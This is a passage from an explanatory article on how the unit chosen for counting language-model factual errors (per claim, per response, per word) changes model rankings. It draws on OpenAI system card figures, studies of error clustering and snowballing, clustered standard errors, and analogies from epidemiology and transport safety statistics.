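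The claim-level ranking is the reverse of the response-level ranking because all three pairs of systems meet the reversal condition. A writes 3 times as many claims as B, and B's error rate is 1.6 times A's. A writes 2.5 times as many claims as C, and C's error rate is 1.5 times A's. C and B meet the condition by the smallest margin, since C writes 1.2 times as many claims as B and B's error rate is 1.07 times C's.

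B and C also rank differently per claim than per sentence. C has a slightly lower error rate per claim but a higher one per sentence, because it averages 1.2 claims per sentence and B averages one, so each of C's sentences has more chances to contain an error.

If errors were independent and response lengths were constant, the response-level rates would be 79% for A, 57% for B and 61% for C. The rates in the table are lower because errors cluster in some responses (A's flawed responses contain 2.5 on average), but the systems rank in the same order.

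An example this clear requires large differences in style. Here, B's claim density is more than six times C's. Successive versions of one company's chatbot usually differ much less, so any reversal in their ranking is likely to be small.

### o3 and GPT-4o in the GPT-5 card

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, contains one such case. OpenAI ran four models with web browsing on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and published three numbers for each model. The first three rows below give those numbers, taken from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The other rows are calculated from them.

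| | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 4.5% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 12.9% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.2 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Wrong claims per response | 0.34 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| All claims per response | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| Responses with a major error, per 100 wrong claims | 14 | 19 | 20 | 20 |

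If a share $p$ of claims is wrong, there are $p/(1-p)$ wrong claims for every correct one. The fourth row is this ratio multiplied by the number of correct claims per response, which is 7.7 × 0.127/0.873 = 1.12 wrong claims per response for o3 and 6.8 × 0.129/0.871 = 1.01 for GPT-4o. The calculation assumes a pooled rate and that every claim counts as either correct or wrong.

o3 has a slightly lower error rate per claim than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but it does worse on both per-response measures. The reversal condition holds because o3 makes 1.13 times as many claims, while GPT-4o's per-claim error rate is only 1.02 times as high. Rounding can't have caused the reversal, because o3 would still have more wrong claims per response even if OpenAI's rounding had favoured GPT-4o as much as possible.

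However, OpenAI counts minor errors in the claim-level rate but not in the response-level rate, so o3 could do worse per response because its mistakes are more serious, even without longer responses. The last row of the table suggests that o3's mistakes are not more serious. For every 100 wrong claims, about 20 responses had a major error with either model, and o3's figure is slightly lower. The models differ in that o3 makes 13% more claims. Comparing 1.12 with 1.01 also avoids the mismatch in which errors are counted, because those figures include the same errors as the claim-level rate.

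The more serious problem is that both gaps could be due to chance. OpenAI reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of prompts for this test. If each model had answered its own random sample, the response-level gap of 1.4 points would need about 6,600 responses per model to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The claim-level gap of 0.2 points would need more than 200,000 claims per model, or about 26,000 responses, and even more if errors cluster. OpenAI presumably tested both models on the same prompts, which would lower these numbers, but a 0.2-point gap would probably still need a very large test to be convincing.

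Grading errors add further doubt about which model ranks higher per claim. The gap of 0.2 points is 2 claims in every 1,000, while OpenAI's grader and its human checkers disagreed on about 250 in every 1,000. Grading errors that affected both models equally would mostly cancel out, but a grader only slightly stricter with one model's style could reverse the order. The fairest reading is that the models tied per claim and that GPT-4o probably made fewer errors per response because its answers contained fewer claims.

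The tie doesn't hold on other tests. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, which covers the public prompts without web access, o3 got 24.2% of claims wrong on FActScore biographies and GPT-4o got less than 7% wrong. Removing web access changed this comparison far more than switching between per-claim and per-response rates could.

### The two GPT-5 models

Both GPT-5 models had lower error rates than their predecessors per claim and per response, but the reductions were larger per response. gpt-5-thinking's claim-level error rate was 65% lower than o3's, and it gave 78% fewer responses with a major error. For gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%.

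We can split these gaps using the derived rows of the table, because the response-level rate is the claim-level error rate times the number of claims per response times the number of flawed responses per wrong claim. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the claim-level error rate fell by 65%, claims per response by 15%, and flawed responses per wrong claim by 28%. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, they fell by 26%, 16% and 9%, respectively.

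Making fewer claims therefore improved both new models' response-level rates. For gpt-5-main, it accounts for most of the difference between 26% and 44%. For gpt-5-thinking, more of the difference comes from the third factor, so either a smaller share of its errors were major or its major errors occurred together in the same responses more often. OpenAI's three numbers don't show which happened, but a count of major errors per response would.

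OpenAI published both response-level and claim-level figures for the GPT-5 models. The response-level figures were more favorable, so someone advertising the models would choose those. For OpenAI's next models, the improvement was usually larger at the claim level.

### GPT-5.2

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI published two sets of figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking that seem to conflict. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, reports that 93.9% of the model's ChatGPT answers with search were free of errors, which means 6.1% contained at least one. The safety report for the same release, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, gives a "hallucination rate" below 1% with browsing in each of five domains, including law, finance and current news.

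The unit probably explains most of the difference. The card doesn't specify a unit for the domain figures, but they are low enough that they are probably per-claim rates. If 0.9% of claims were wrong, each answer had seven claims and errors were independent, 6.1% of answers would contain an error. OpenAI gives the same explanation in a note to the announcement, saying that claim-level rates are far lower because most responses contain many claims.

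The announcement compares models only by per-response error rate. With search, the share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 6.1%, a relative drop of about 30%. Without search, it fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a relative drop of about 6%.

The card also charts both rates for ordinary ChatGPT prompts. The news site Aigazine read the charts as showing errors in 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. If these second-hand readings are right, both units rank the three models the same way. The readings also suggest that the test had changed since August, when GPT-5 Thinking's rates were 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses. Its per-claim rate would have fallen by about three quarters while its per-response rate rose, so comparisons between cards are unsafe in either unit.

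### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5.4* that the new model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. The prompts came from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, so they were harder than ordinary prompts.

The smaller response-level improvement has two plausible explanations. GPT-5.4 may have made more claims per response. If errors were rare enough for the response-level rate to be roughly proportional to the number of claims times the per-claim error rate, about 22% more claims would turn a 33% reduction into an 18% one. Alternatively, the response-level rate may have been near its ceiling. If errors were independent and the number of claims didn't change, the two reductions would be consistent if about 80% of GPT-5.2's responses contained an error. That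 rate would be extraordinary in normal use but is possible for prompts collected because earlier models had failed on them. OpenAI warns that error rates on similar prompts in a later test should be much higher than in production.

Answer lengths from another test, a set of health conversations called HealthBench, do not settle what caused the gap between 33% and 18%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives mean lengths of 3,311 characters for GPT-5.4 and 2,676 for GPT-5.2. This 24% difference is close to the calculated 22% and would favour the first explanation. But seven weeks later OpenAI published figures from an updated version of the benchmark, in which GPT-5.4's answers were 14% shorter than GPT-5.2's, at 2,275 characters to 2,645, so the earlier match was probably a coincidence.

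Those revised lengths appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which also shows the widest gap between per-claim and per-response results in any of these releases. On user-flagged prompts, GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more factual claims per response.

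Taken literally, the claim-level figure would mean that GPT-5.4 got at most 81% of its claims right, since a share 23% higher than GPT-5.4's can't exceed 100%. OpenAI more likely means that claims were 23% less likely to be wrong, which is how it phrased the GPT-5.4 result.

On that reading, OpenAI's explanation holds up well. Assuming independent errors, the ceiling effect alone could shrink a 23% improvement to 3% only if about 98% of GPT-5.4's responses contained an error. If 65% did, GPT-5.5 would need to make about 23% more claims per response to produce the published figures, and if 90% did, about 16% more. An increase of this size is believable, since GPT-5.5's answers were 15% longer than GPT-5.4's on the version of HealthBench for clinicians, although the two models' answers were about equal in length on the main version.

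| Comparison | Prompts | Reduction in claim-level error rate | Reduction in share of responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking and o3 | typical ChatGPT use | 65% | 78% (major errors) |
| gpt-5-main and GPT-4o | typical ChatGPT use | 26% | 44% (major errors) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | flagged by users | 33% | 18% (any error) |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | flagged by users | 23%, if "more likely to be correct" means fewer errors | 3% (any error) |

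The pattern changes between the second and third rows, but the prompts and the definition of a flawed response change too. Harder prompts and a stricter definition both push the response-level rate towards its ceiling, where improvements look smaller. The table is therefore weak evidence that newer models write longer answers in general. GPT-5.5 is the only model in the table for which OpenAI reports an increase in claims per response.

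In all four rows, the newer model does better by both units, though GPT-5.5 came close to a reversal. If it had made only about 3% more claims per response, with each claim as reliable as before, its advantage at the response level would have disappeared, assuming the response-level rate stayed roughly proportional to the number of claims.

### Releases that publicize or report only one unit

OpenAI's headline figures for GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster model it released in May 2026, were about claims. OpenAI said the model produced "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged (The Verge, 2026).

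"Fewer claims" can mean a lower claim-level rate or a lower count per response, and the two differ when answers change length. If a model halved the length of its answers and kept the same error rate, it would produce 50% fewer hallucinated claims. OpenAI probably means the rate, since the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) defines its two measures as the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of responses with at least one. Shorter answers don't seem to explain the improvement either, since the new model's responses averaged 1,922 characters on HealthBench, compared with 1,724 for GPT-5.3 Instant, although OpenAI described them as "tighter". The card charts both measures for three sets of prompts, including the response-level results missing from the headline.

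In June 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the claim-level rate for user-flagged conversations. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives the share of responses with any error and a new measure, the share that repeat the specific error the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. OpenAI used the same two measures for GPT-6 Astra in September and reported that it made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

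Unlike the claim-level rate, the new measure has the same denominator for every model, as in speech recognition, because each prompt comes with one known error. A model therefore can't lower its score by adding true statements, though it can by leaving the subject out. The measure also covers only mistakes that earlier models made, so it can't detect a new kind of error.

Without a claim-level rate or a count of claims, nobody outside OpenAI can tell why the response-level rate changed. A "slight" improvement like GPT-5.6 Sol's could come from slightly more reliable claims in answers of the same length, much more reliable claims in longer answers, as with GPT-5.5, or even less reliable claims in shorter answers. The last explanation is worth checking because GPT-5.6 Sol's HealthBench answers averaged 1,764 characters, 24% fewer than GPT-5.5's. The mean number of claims per response on the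 flagged prompts would narrow down the explanations.

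## How errors cluster within an answer

Errors in real answers tend to cluster. The earlier formula for the share of responses with an error assumed that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim doesn't change the chance that the next is wrong. But a model that knows little about a person will get many facts in the biography wrong, and a false statement at the start may lead to others that build on it. Some responses therefore contain many errors while others have none. For the same claim-level error rate, this clustering lowers the response-level rate. It also makes the estimate of the claim-level rate less precise than the number of claims suggests.

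### A model with correlated errors

One simple model of clustering gives each response its own error probability, low for a familiar topic and high for an obscure one. Every claim in the response is then wrong with that probability. In the beta-binomial model, these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are the claim-level error rate $p$ and the correlation $\rho$ between errors in two claims from the same response. If $\rho$ is 0, all responses have the same error probability, and if $\rho$ is 1, each response is entirely right or entirely wrong.

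The probability that a response with $n$ claims contains no error is

$$P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{p}{1 + j\rho/(1-\rho)}\right)$$

Each factor is the probability that the next claim is right, given that all the earlier ones were. With 10 claims, $p$ = 5% and $\rho$ = 0.2, the product is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.967 × … × 0.985 = 0.76, so 24% of responses contain an error. If errors were independent, 40% would. The factors rise because each right claim makes it more likely that the topic is easy. A wrong claim makes it more likely that the topic is hard, so the probability that another given claim is also wrong rises from 5% to $p + \rho(1-p)$, which is coincidentally also 24%.

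Both calculations give an average of 0.5 errors per response. With the correlation, responses that contain errors have 2.1 on average, compared with 1.2 if errors are independent. The effect is larger in longer responses, as the table shows for a claim-level error rate of 5%.

| Correlation between claims | Responses with an error, 10 claims | Responses with an error, 30 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 79% |
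| 0.05 | 34% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 37% |

Two systems with the same claim-level error rate and response length can have very different response-level error rates if their errors cluster differently. Clustering alone can even reverse a ranking. A system with 9% of its claims wrong and a correlation of 0.2 between errors makes an error in 39% of its ten-claim responses, slightly fewer than a system with 5% of its claims wrong and independent errors.

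Correlations of this size are realistic. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had Claude check the claims in long answers from 11 open models and estimated how much the error rate varied between responses. For Qwen3-32B, these estimates imply a correlation of about 0.2 on general topics and about 0.4 on biographies. Errors probably cluster more in biographies because a model tends to know either a lot about a person or very little.

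### Position and momentum

ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, measured where errors fall by asking models for five facts at a time. They wrote 600 sets of five questions on Wikipedia topics, half from the most-viewed pages and half from the least-viewed. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered each question alone and also answered all five in a single request. Another model graded the answers against known correct ones, and agreed with a human grader on about 95% of the facts in the long answers.

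In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, or about 5 points per position. Accuracy also depended on the answers just before. It was 57% after four right answers in a row (baseline 30%) and 24% after three wrong answers in a row (baseline 45%). Ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum and interpret it as errors and successes reinforcing themselves.

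Differences in difficulty between topics could produce most of the measured momentum without that explanation. Half the topics were obscure, so a run of four right answers will mostly come from topics the model knows well. In the beta-binomial model, no error causes another, yet with an average accuracy of 40% and a correlation of 0.1, it predicts 58% accuracy after four right answers and 30% after three wrong ones.

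The decline in accuracy with position doesn't cluster errors on its own. Suppose every response had ten claims and the error rate rose steadily from 1% on the first to 9% on the tenth, with errors otherwise independent. About 40% of responses would contain an error, the same as with a constant 5% rate. The decline matters because it raises the claim-level error rate of longer answers.

Chakrabarti found a similar decline in ordinary long answers, with the error rate rising significantly over the course of a response in 20 of 22 combinations of model and test. On general topics, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from about 11% at the start to 28% at the end, while the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, went from 63% to 72%. Chakrabarti reports these as relative increases of 153% and 14%, and concludes that bigger models are less reliable. That conclusion depends on dividing by the starting rate, which is much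 lower for the big models. In percentage points, the increases are 17 and 9, and for the four sizes in between they range from 15 to 23, with no upward trend as size increases. Qwen3-32B's error rate per claim at the end of its answers is also less than half of Qwen3-0.6B's at the start.

Summaries show the same pattern, even though the model's input contains all the facts it needs. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, cut summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the source document supported each part. For long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B of documents of about 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle and then recovered. Mistral 7B, one of the four models tested, also showed no consistent decline, so errors don't always increase towards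 the end of long outputs.

Fiction may be different. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that the number of contradictions in long stories written by language models grew roughly in proportion to length, as it would if the rate per word were constant.

### Why later claims are less reliable

Later claims could be wrong more often because a model states the best-known facts first and more obscure ones later. Early errors could also lead to later ones. Or a prompt that asks for more may be harder to answer, whatever the order of the claims. These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary answers, where position, length and earlier errors all change together.

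Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, gave GPT-4o the same prompts with different length instructions. When the requested length of a biography rose from 100 to 500 words, the share of correct claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, and the first 100 words are as accurate as the short biography, then about 10.5% of the claims in the other 400 words are wrong, nearly twice the short biography's error rate of 5.5%.

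To test whether the length of the preceding text was responsible, they had GPT-4o write a 200-word section on a person's career after a section on the person's early life. Lengthening the early-life section from 100 to about 400 words barely changed the career section's accuracy, from 92.50% to 92.26%. They then compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, for example from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career. Both results suggest that GPT-4o was running out of facts it knew well. They are also evidence against a two-part request being harder in itself.

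*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. Models answered from retrieved documents, and prompts for concise answers produced a higher share of supported claims than prompts for verbose ones, with 50 answers in each style. The paper attributes the difference to shorter answers giving the grader fewer claims to reject. But having fewer claims doesn't by itself raise the share that is supported, so the verbose answers must have contained a larger proportion of unsupported claims.

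Asking for several facts together seems to make smaller models less accurate. In ul Islam and colleagues' study, 14 of the 16 models answered the same questions less accurately in a combined request than one at a time. The obscurity of the facts can't explain that gap, because the facts were identical, but it might explain part of the decline in accuracy from earlier questions to later ones. A model wrote the questions from a Wikipedia article, and if it followed the order of the article, the fifth question would tend to concern a smaller detail than the first.

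The idea that errors lead to further errors became prominent in 2023, when Zhang, Press and colleagues described "snowballing", in which a model gives a wrong answer and then supports it with further false statements, some of which it can recognize as false when it sees them alone. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), three models answered 200 short factual questions each, and 128 of the 600 responses stated a wrong fact and followed it with at least one claim that built on it. Errors can also carry over between turns of a conversation. In *HalluHard* (2026), 16 of the 299 wrong references in GPT-5's first replies reappeared in later replies, as did 34 of the 166 in GPT-5.2's.

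The effect seems weak in biographies. Zhao and colleagues changed a fact in the opening sentence, such as a birth date, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Accuracy fell by only half a point in the second sentence and rose slightly across the whole remaining text, from 90.8% to 91.2%. But little in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. A wrong profession or nationality would have been a harder test, and a wrong answer that the rest of the text has to justify would have been harder still.

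Chakrabarti argues for a stronger effect, using the error rate of each claim given the label of the previous claim. The figures below come only from responses that contain both supported and unsupported claims, which is meant to exclude topics that a model knows perfectly or not at all.

| Model | Error rate after a supported claim | Error rate after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
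| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Chakrabarti takes the rising ratio as evidence that errors snowball faster in bigger models. But the difference, which roughly equals the correlation between neighbouring claims, is flat from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The restriction also only partly controls for difficulty, because responses with one error in twelve claims qualify, and so do those with eleven. Some of the remaining correlation must come from some topics being harder than others.

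The best evidence that errors cause later errors comes from tasks in which no item is more obscure than another. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks that require long outputs and have exactly one right answer. In one task, models had to swap A with T and C with G throughout a DNA sequence. The researchers changed right letters to wrong ones, or wrong letters to right ones, in a model's partial answer, then had the model generate a later letter again. Wrong letters earlier in the answer made the new letter less accurate. The share of wrong letters in the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Length also had a separate effect, but 95% of it appeared within the first 67 letters.

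How far this carries over to factual prose is uncertain. A model writing out a DNA sequence can lose its place, which has no real equivalent in a biography. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models keeping a running sum over many turns make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and that hiding the older turns helps. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared when the models used a thinking mode, so models that reason before they answer may be less affected. In factual answers, obscure facts probably cause most of the decline, and propagation probably matters mainly when later claims depend on an earlier one.

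### How much information the claims carry

Clustering matters for statistics whatever its cause. If a grader finds one error in a biography, the other claims in it are more likely to be wrong too, so checking them adds less information than checking claims from other biographies. Suppose every response has $m$ claims and any two claims in a response have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the claim-level rate is then larger than under independence by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

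$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The 1 in the design effect stands for a claim's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlation with each of the other $m-1$ claims in the response. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. A test with 3,000 claims in responses of 30 has a design effect of 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 when $\rho$ = 0.1, so it is about as informative as 770 independent claims. Responses of 30 claims are common; the open-ended answers that Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) split into claims in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* averaged 29.

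If 5% of those 3,000 claims are wrong, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 4.2% to 5.8%. The corrected interval runs from about 3.5% to 6.5%. Longer answers hardly help: with a correlation of 0.1, 100 responses can never carry the information of more than 1,000 independent claims, however long they are. An evaluator with a fixed grading budget would usually learn more by checking a few claims in each of many responses than by checking every claim in a few. (This works for the claim-level rate, but a response-level rate requires checking the whole response.)

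The correction also affects the near-tie between o3 and GPT-4o in OpenAI's GPT-5 tests. With about eight claims per response and a correlation of 0.1, reliably comparing their claim-level error rates would require more than 340,000 claims per model, rather than the 200,000 calculated by assuming independent errors.

The same problem arises when evaluators collect several responses to each prompt. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258. This gave a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.171, which reduced 8,830 responses to an effective sample of about 1,716 and made its published intervals about 2.3 times too narrow. The correction hardly matters when clusters are very small. In simulations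 for *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), uncorrected 95% intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time when samples had about 2.6 texts per person.

### Clustered standard errors and resampling

Evaluators don't need to estimate $\rho$ to correct their intervals. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. Applied to a pooled claim-level rate, the formula is approximately

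$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sum n_i}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(k_i - R_{\text{claim}}\,n_i\right)^2}$$

The term in brackets is the number of errors in a response minus the number expected at the overall rate. If the overall rate is 5%, a response with 6 errors in 30 claims has 4.5 more than expected and adds 4.5² = 20.25 to the sum. Six responses with one extra error each would add only 6 in total, so the standard error grows when errors cluster in the same responses.

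Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests, grouping related questions into clusters. The clustered standard errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage. They were 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same math problems in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

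Resampling whole responses, or the cluster bootstrap, gives similar intervals and works for almost any measure. For a test with 100 responses, it has three steps:

1. Draw 100 responses at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keep all the claims in each one.
2. Calculate the error rate for this new sample.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

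Drawing individual claims rather than whole responses would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow. If several responses share a prompt, the evaluator should draw whole prompts. In *Who Gets Named*, drawing single responses made some intervals about a third too narrow. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) simulated survey respondents with language models. Its intervals from drawing whole prompts were a median of 2.27 times as wide as those from drawing single respondents.

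When comparing two systems on the same prompts, each draw should keep both systems' answers to a prompt together. The effect of prompts that are hard for both then largely cancels out, which can narrow the interval for the difference. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements clustered errors and paired comparisons of this kind.

These methods need a reasonable number of clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals, including clustered ones, can be too narrow in tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For claims in long answers, the relevant count is the number of responses, so a test with 3,000 claims from 100 responses is small.

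Reports also have to state which unit the numerator counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts about half of the responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts with a harmful response from the published numbers, but not the share of responses that were harmful.

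### When length and accuracy are related

Clustered standard errors correct the estimated uncertainty of an error rate, but they don't determine which rate to report. If longer responses are also less accurate, the rate pooled across all responses differs from the average of the per-response rates, and collecting more data won't remove the difference. Statisticians call this informative cluster size, because the size of a cluster (here, the length of a response) helps predict the outcomes in it.

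Suppose half of a system's biographies have 100 words and half have 500, and their error rates are the 5.5% and 9.5% that Zhao and colleagues measured. The averaged rate, which is the expected share of wrong claims in a randomly drawn response, is 7.5%. The pooled rate, which is the probability that a randomly drawn claim is wrong, is 8.8% if claims are proportional to words, because the long biographies then contain five-sixths of the claims.

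A model's longer biographies can also be more accurate than its shorter ones, if it writes more about famous people and is more accurate about them than about obscure people. Asking for a longer biography of any one person would still lower accuracy.

Medical researchers face the same choice in trials that assign whole clusters of patients, such as hospitals or villages, to a treatment. They can average the effect over patients, which gives larger clusters more weight, or over clusters. The choice can change a trial's conclusion. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* gives an example in which the estimated odds ratio (1 means no effect) ranged from 1.38 to 1.83 on the same data. The estimates that averaged over patients could reach statistical significance, while those that averaged over clusters did not.

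Using a more elaborate model doesn't remove the need to choose between the pooled and averaged rates. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* explains that mixed-effects models, which give each cluster its own baseline, can be biased for both averages when cluster size is informative. These models weight clusters according to how variable the data are, which generally matches neither equal weight per patient nor equal weight per hospital. The beta-binomial model has a similar weakness because it assumes that a response's error probability is unrelated to its length. An evaluator can avoid this bias by calculating the pooled or averaged rate directly and resampling whole responses to get its interval.

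## Risk, rate and exposure

Epidemiologists have separate names for three quantities that a report on a language model might call an error rate. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) defines risk as the probability that an event happens to a person within a stated period. An incidence rate is the number of new events divided by exposure, which in medicine is usually the total time people were observed while the event could still happen to them. Prevalence is the share of people who have a condition at one moment.

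Suppose researchers follow five healthy people for four years and record who catches a certain disease.

| Person | What happened | Years at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stayed well | 4 |
| 2 | stayed well | 4 |
| 3 | fell ill after one year and soon recovered | 1 |
| 4 | fell ill after three years and was still ill at the end | 3 |
| 5 | moved away after two years, still well | 2 |

Two of the five people fell ill, so the crude four-year risk is 40%. The five spent a total of 14 years at risk, counting only the time before a first illness, so the incidence rate is 2/14, or about 14 cases per 100 person-years. At the end of the fourth year, one of the four people the researchers can still examine is ill, so the prevalence is 25%.

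The response-level error rate is a risk whose period is one response instead of the four years. A risk means little without its period. A 40% chance of illness is much worse over one year than over ten, and a 40% response-level rate is much worse for answers of ten claims than for answers of a hundred. Errors per 1,000 tokens and errors per claim are incidence rates measured over text instead of time. The claim-level rate is also the risk that a randomly chosen claim is wrong, because a claim can be wrong only once.

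The share of words inside errors is closest to prevalence. For a rare condition, prevalence is roughly the incidence rate times the average duration of an illness. Likewise, this share is the number of errors per word times the average length of an error in words. If a text has 5 errors per 1,000 words, the share is 1% when annotators mark two words per error and 5.5% when they mark eleven. Those were the lengths of the two ways of marking the ultrasound advice in RAGTruth.

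### Deaths per kilometre, per hour and per journey

Researchers comparing modes of travel can divide deaths by time, distance or journeys, and the choice changes which mode looks safest. *Fatal and Serious Injury Rates for Different Travel Modes in Victoria, Australia* (Ibrahim, Logan and colleagues, 2022) reports rates by time, distance and number of stops, where each stop roughly corresponds to one leg of a journey.

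| | Deaths per 100 million minutes | Deaths per 100 million km | Deaths per 100 million stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | 0.19 | 0.37 | 4.05 |
| Pedestrians | 0.20 | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| Cyclists | 0.34 | 1.83 | 8.42 |
| Safest first | drivers, pedestrians, cyclists | drivers, cyclists, pedestrians | pedestrians, drivers, cyclists |

Only about eight cyclists died per year, so chance could explain some of these gaps. The counts are much larger when serious injuries are included, and whether drivers or pedestrians have the higher rate still depends on the unit. Drivers had more deaths and serious injuries per 100 million minutes (3.9, against 3.2 for pedestrians), but pedestrians had more per 100 million kilometres (44, against 7.7 for drivers). The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either comparison.

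Speed has the same role here as claim density has in text. The injury rate per kilometre is the rate per minute divided by speed in kilometres per minute. Drivers in Victoria travelled about seven times as fast as pedestrians, so their injury rate per kilometre was lower even though their rate per minute was slightly higher.

Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw (2012), in *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode*, argue for dividing by time. In England, men's death rate per kilometre was 16 times as high for walking as for driving. Per hour, the rates for driving, walking and cycling were within a factor of three of each other, and cycling was the most dangerous instead of walking. They prefer time because people in many countries spend about an hour a day travelling, however they travel. It seems sound to choose a denominator that stays the same when people switch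 from one option to another, but that isn't always time. Someone choosing how to get to a particular office has a fixed journey to make, and a slower way of travelling takes longer.

Comparing flights with ferries gives a starker reversal. The European Transport Safety Council's *Transport Safety Performance in the EU* (2003) estimates 0.035 deaths per 100 million passenger-kilometres for flights within the EU and 0.25 for ferries, but 16 deaths per 100 million passenger-hours for flights and 8 for ferries. The death rate for flights is therefore about one-seventh of the rate for ferries per passenger-kilometre, and twice the rate for ferries per passenger-hour.

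Official tables don't always make the denominator easy to see. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' table *Fatality Rates by Mode* lists deaths per vehicle-mile for car occupants, per head of population for people outside vehicles and per flight hour for airlines in the same row. In Britain, the Office of Rail Regulation's *Britain’s railways current health and safety performance* (2014) gives 2.8 car deaths "per billion passenger journeys" for 2003. A minister's answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2002) gives 4 per 100 million journeys for 2000, or 40 per billion.

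The rail regulator's label is almost certainly wrong. The regulator reports 1.4 deaths for cars in 2011, the same figure that a later ministerial answer, Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*, gives per billion kilometres. The regulator also cites a government table whose unit is a billion kilometres travelled, according to the Department for Transport's *Modal comparisons*.

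### Infections per patient-day and per device-day

Hospitals usually divide infections by time too, because a patient who stays for a month has more opportunity to catch one than a patient who stays overnight. They count infections per 1,000 patient-days, or per 1,000 days of device use for infections that come from a catheter or ventilator.

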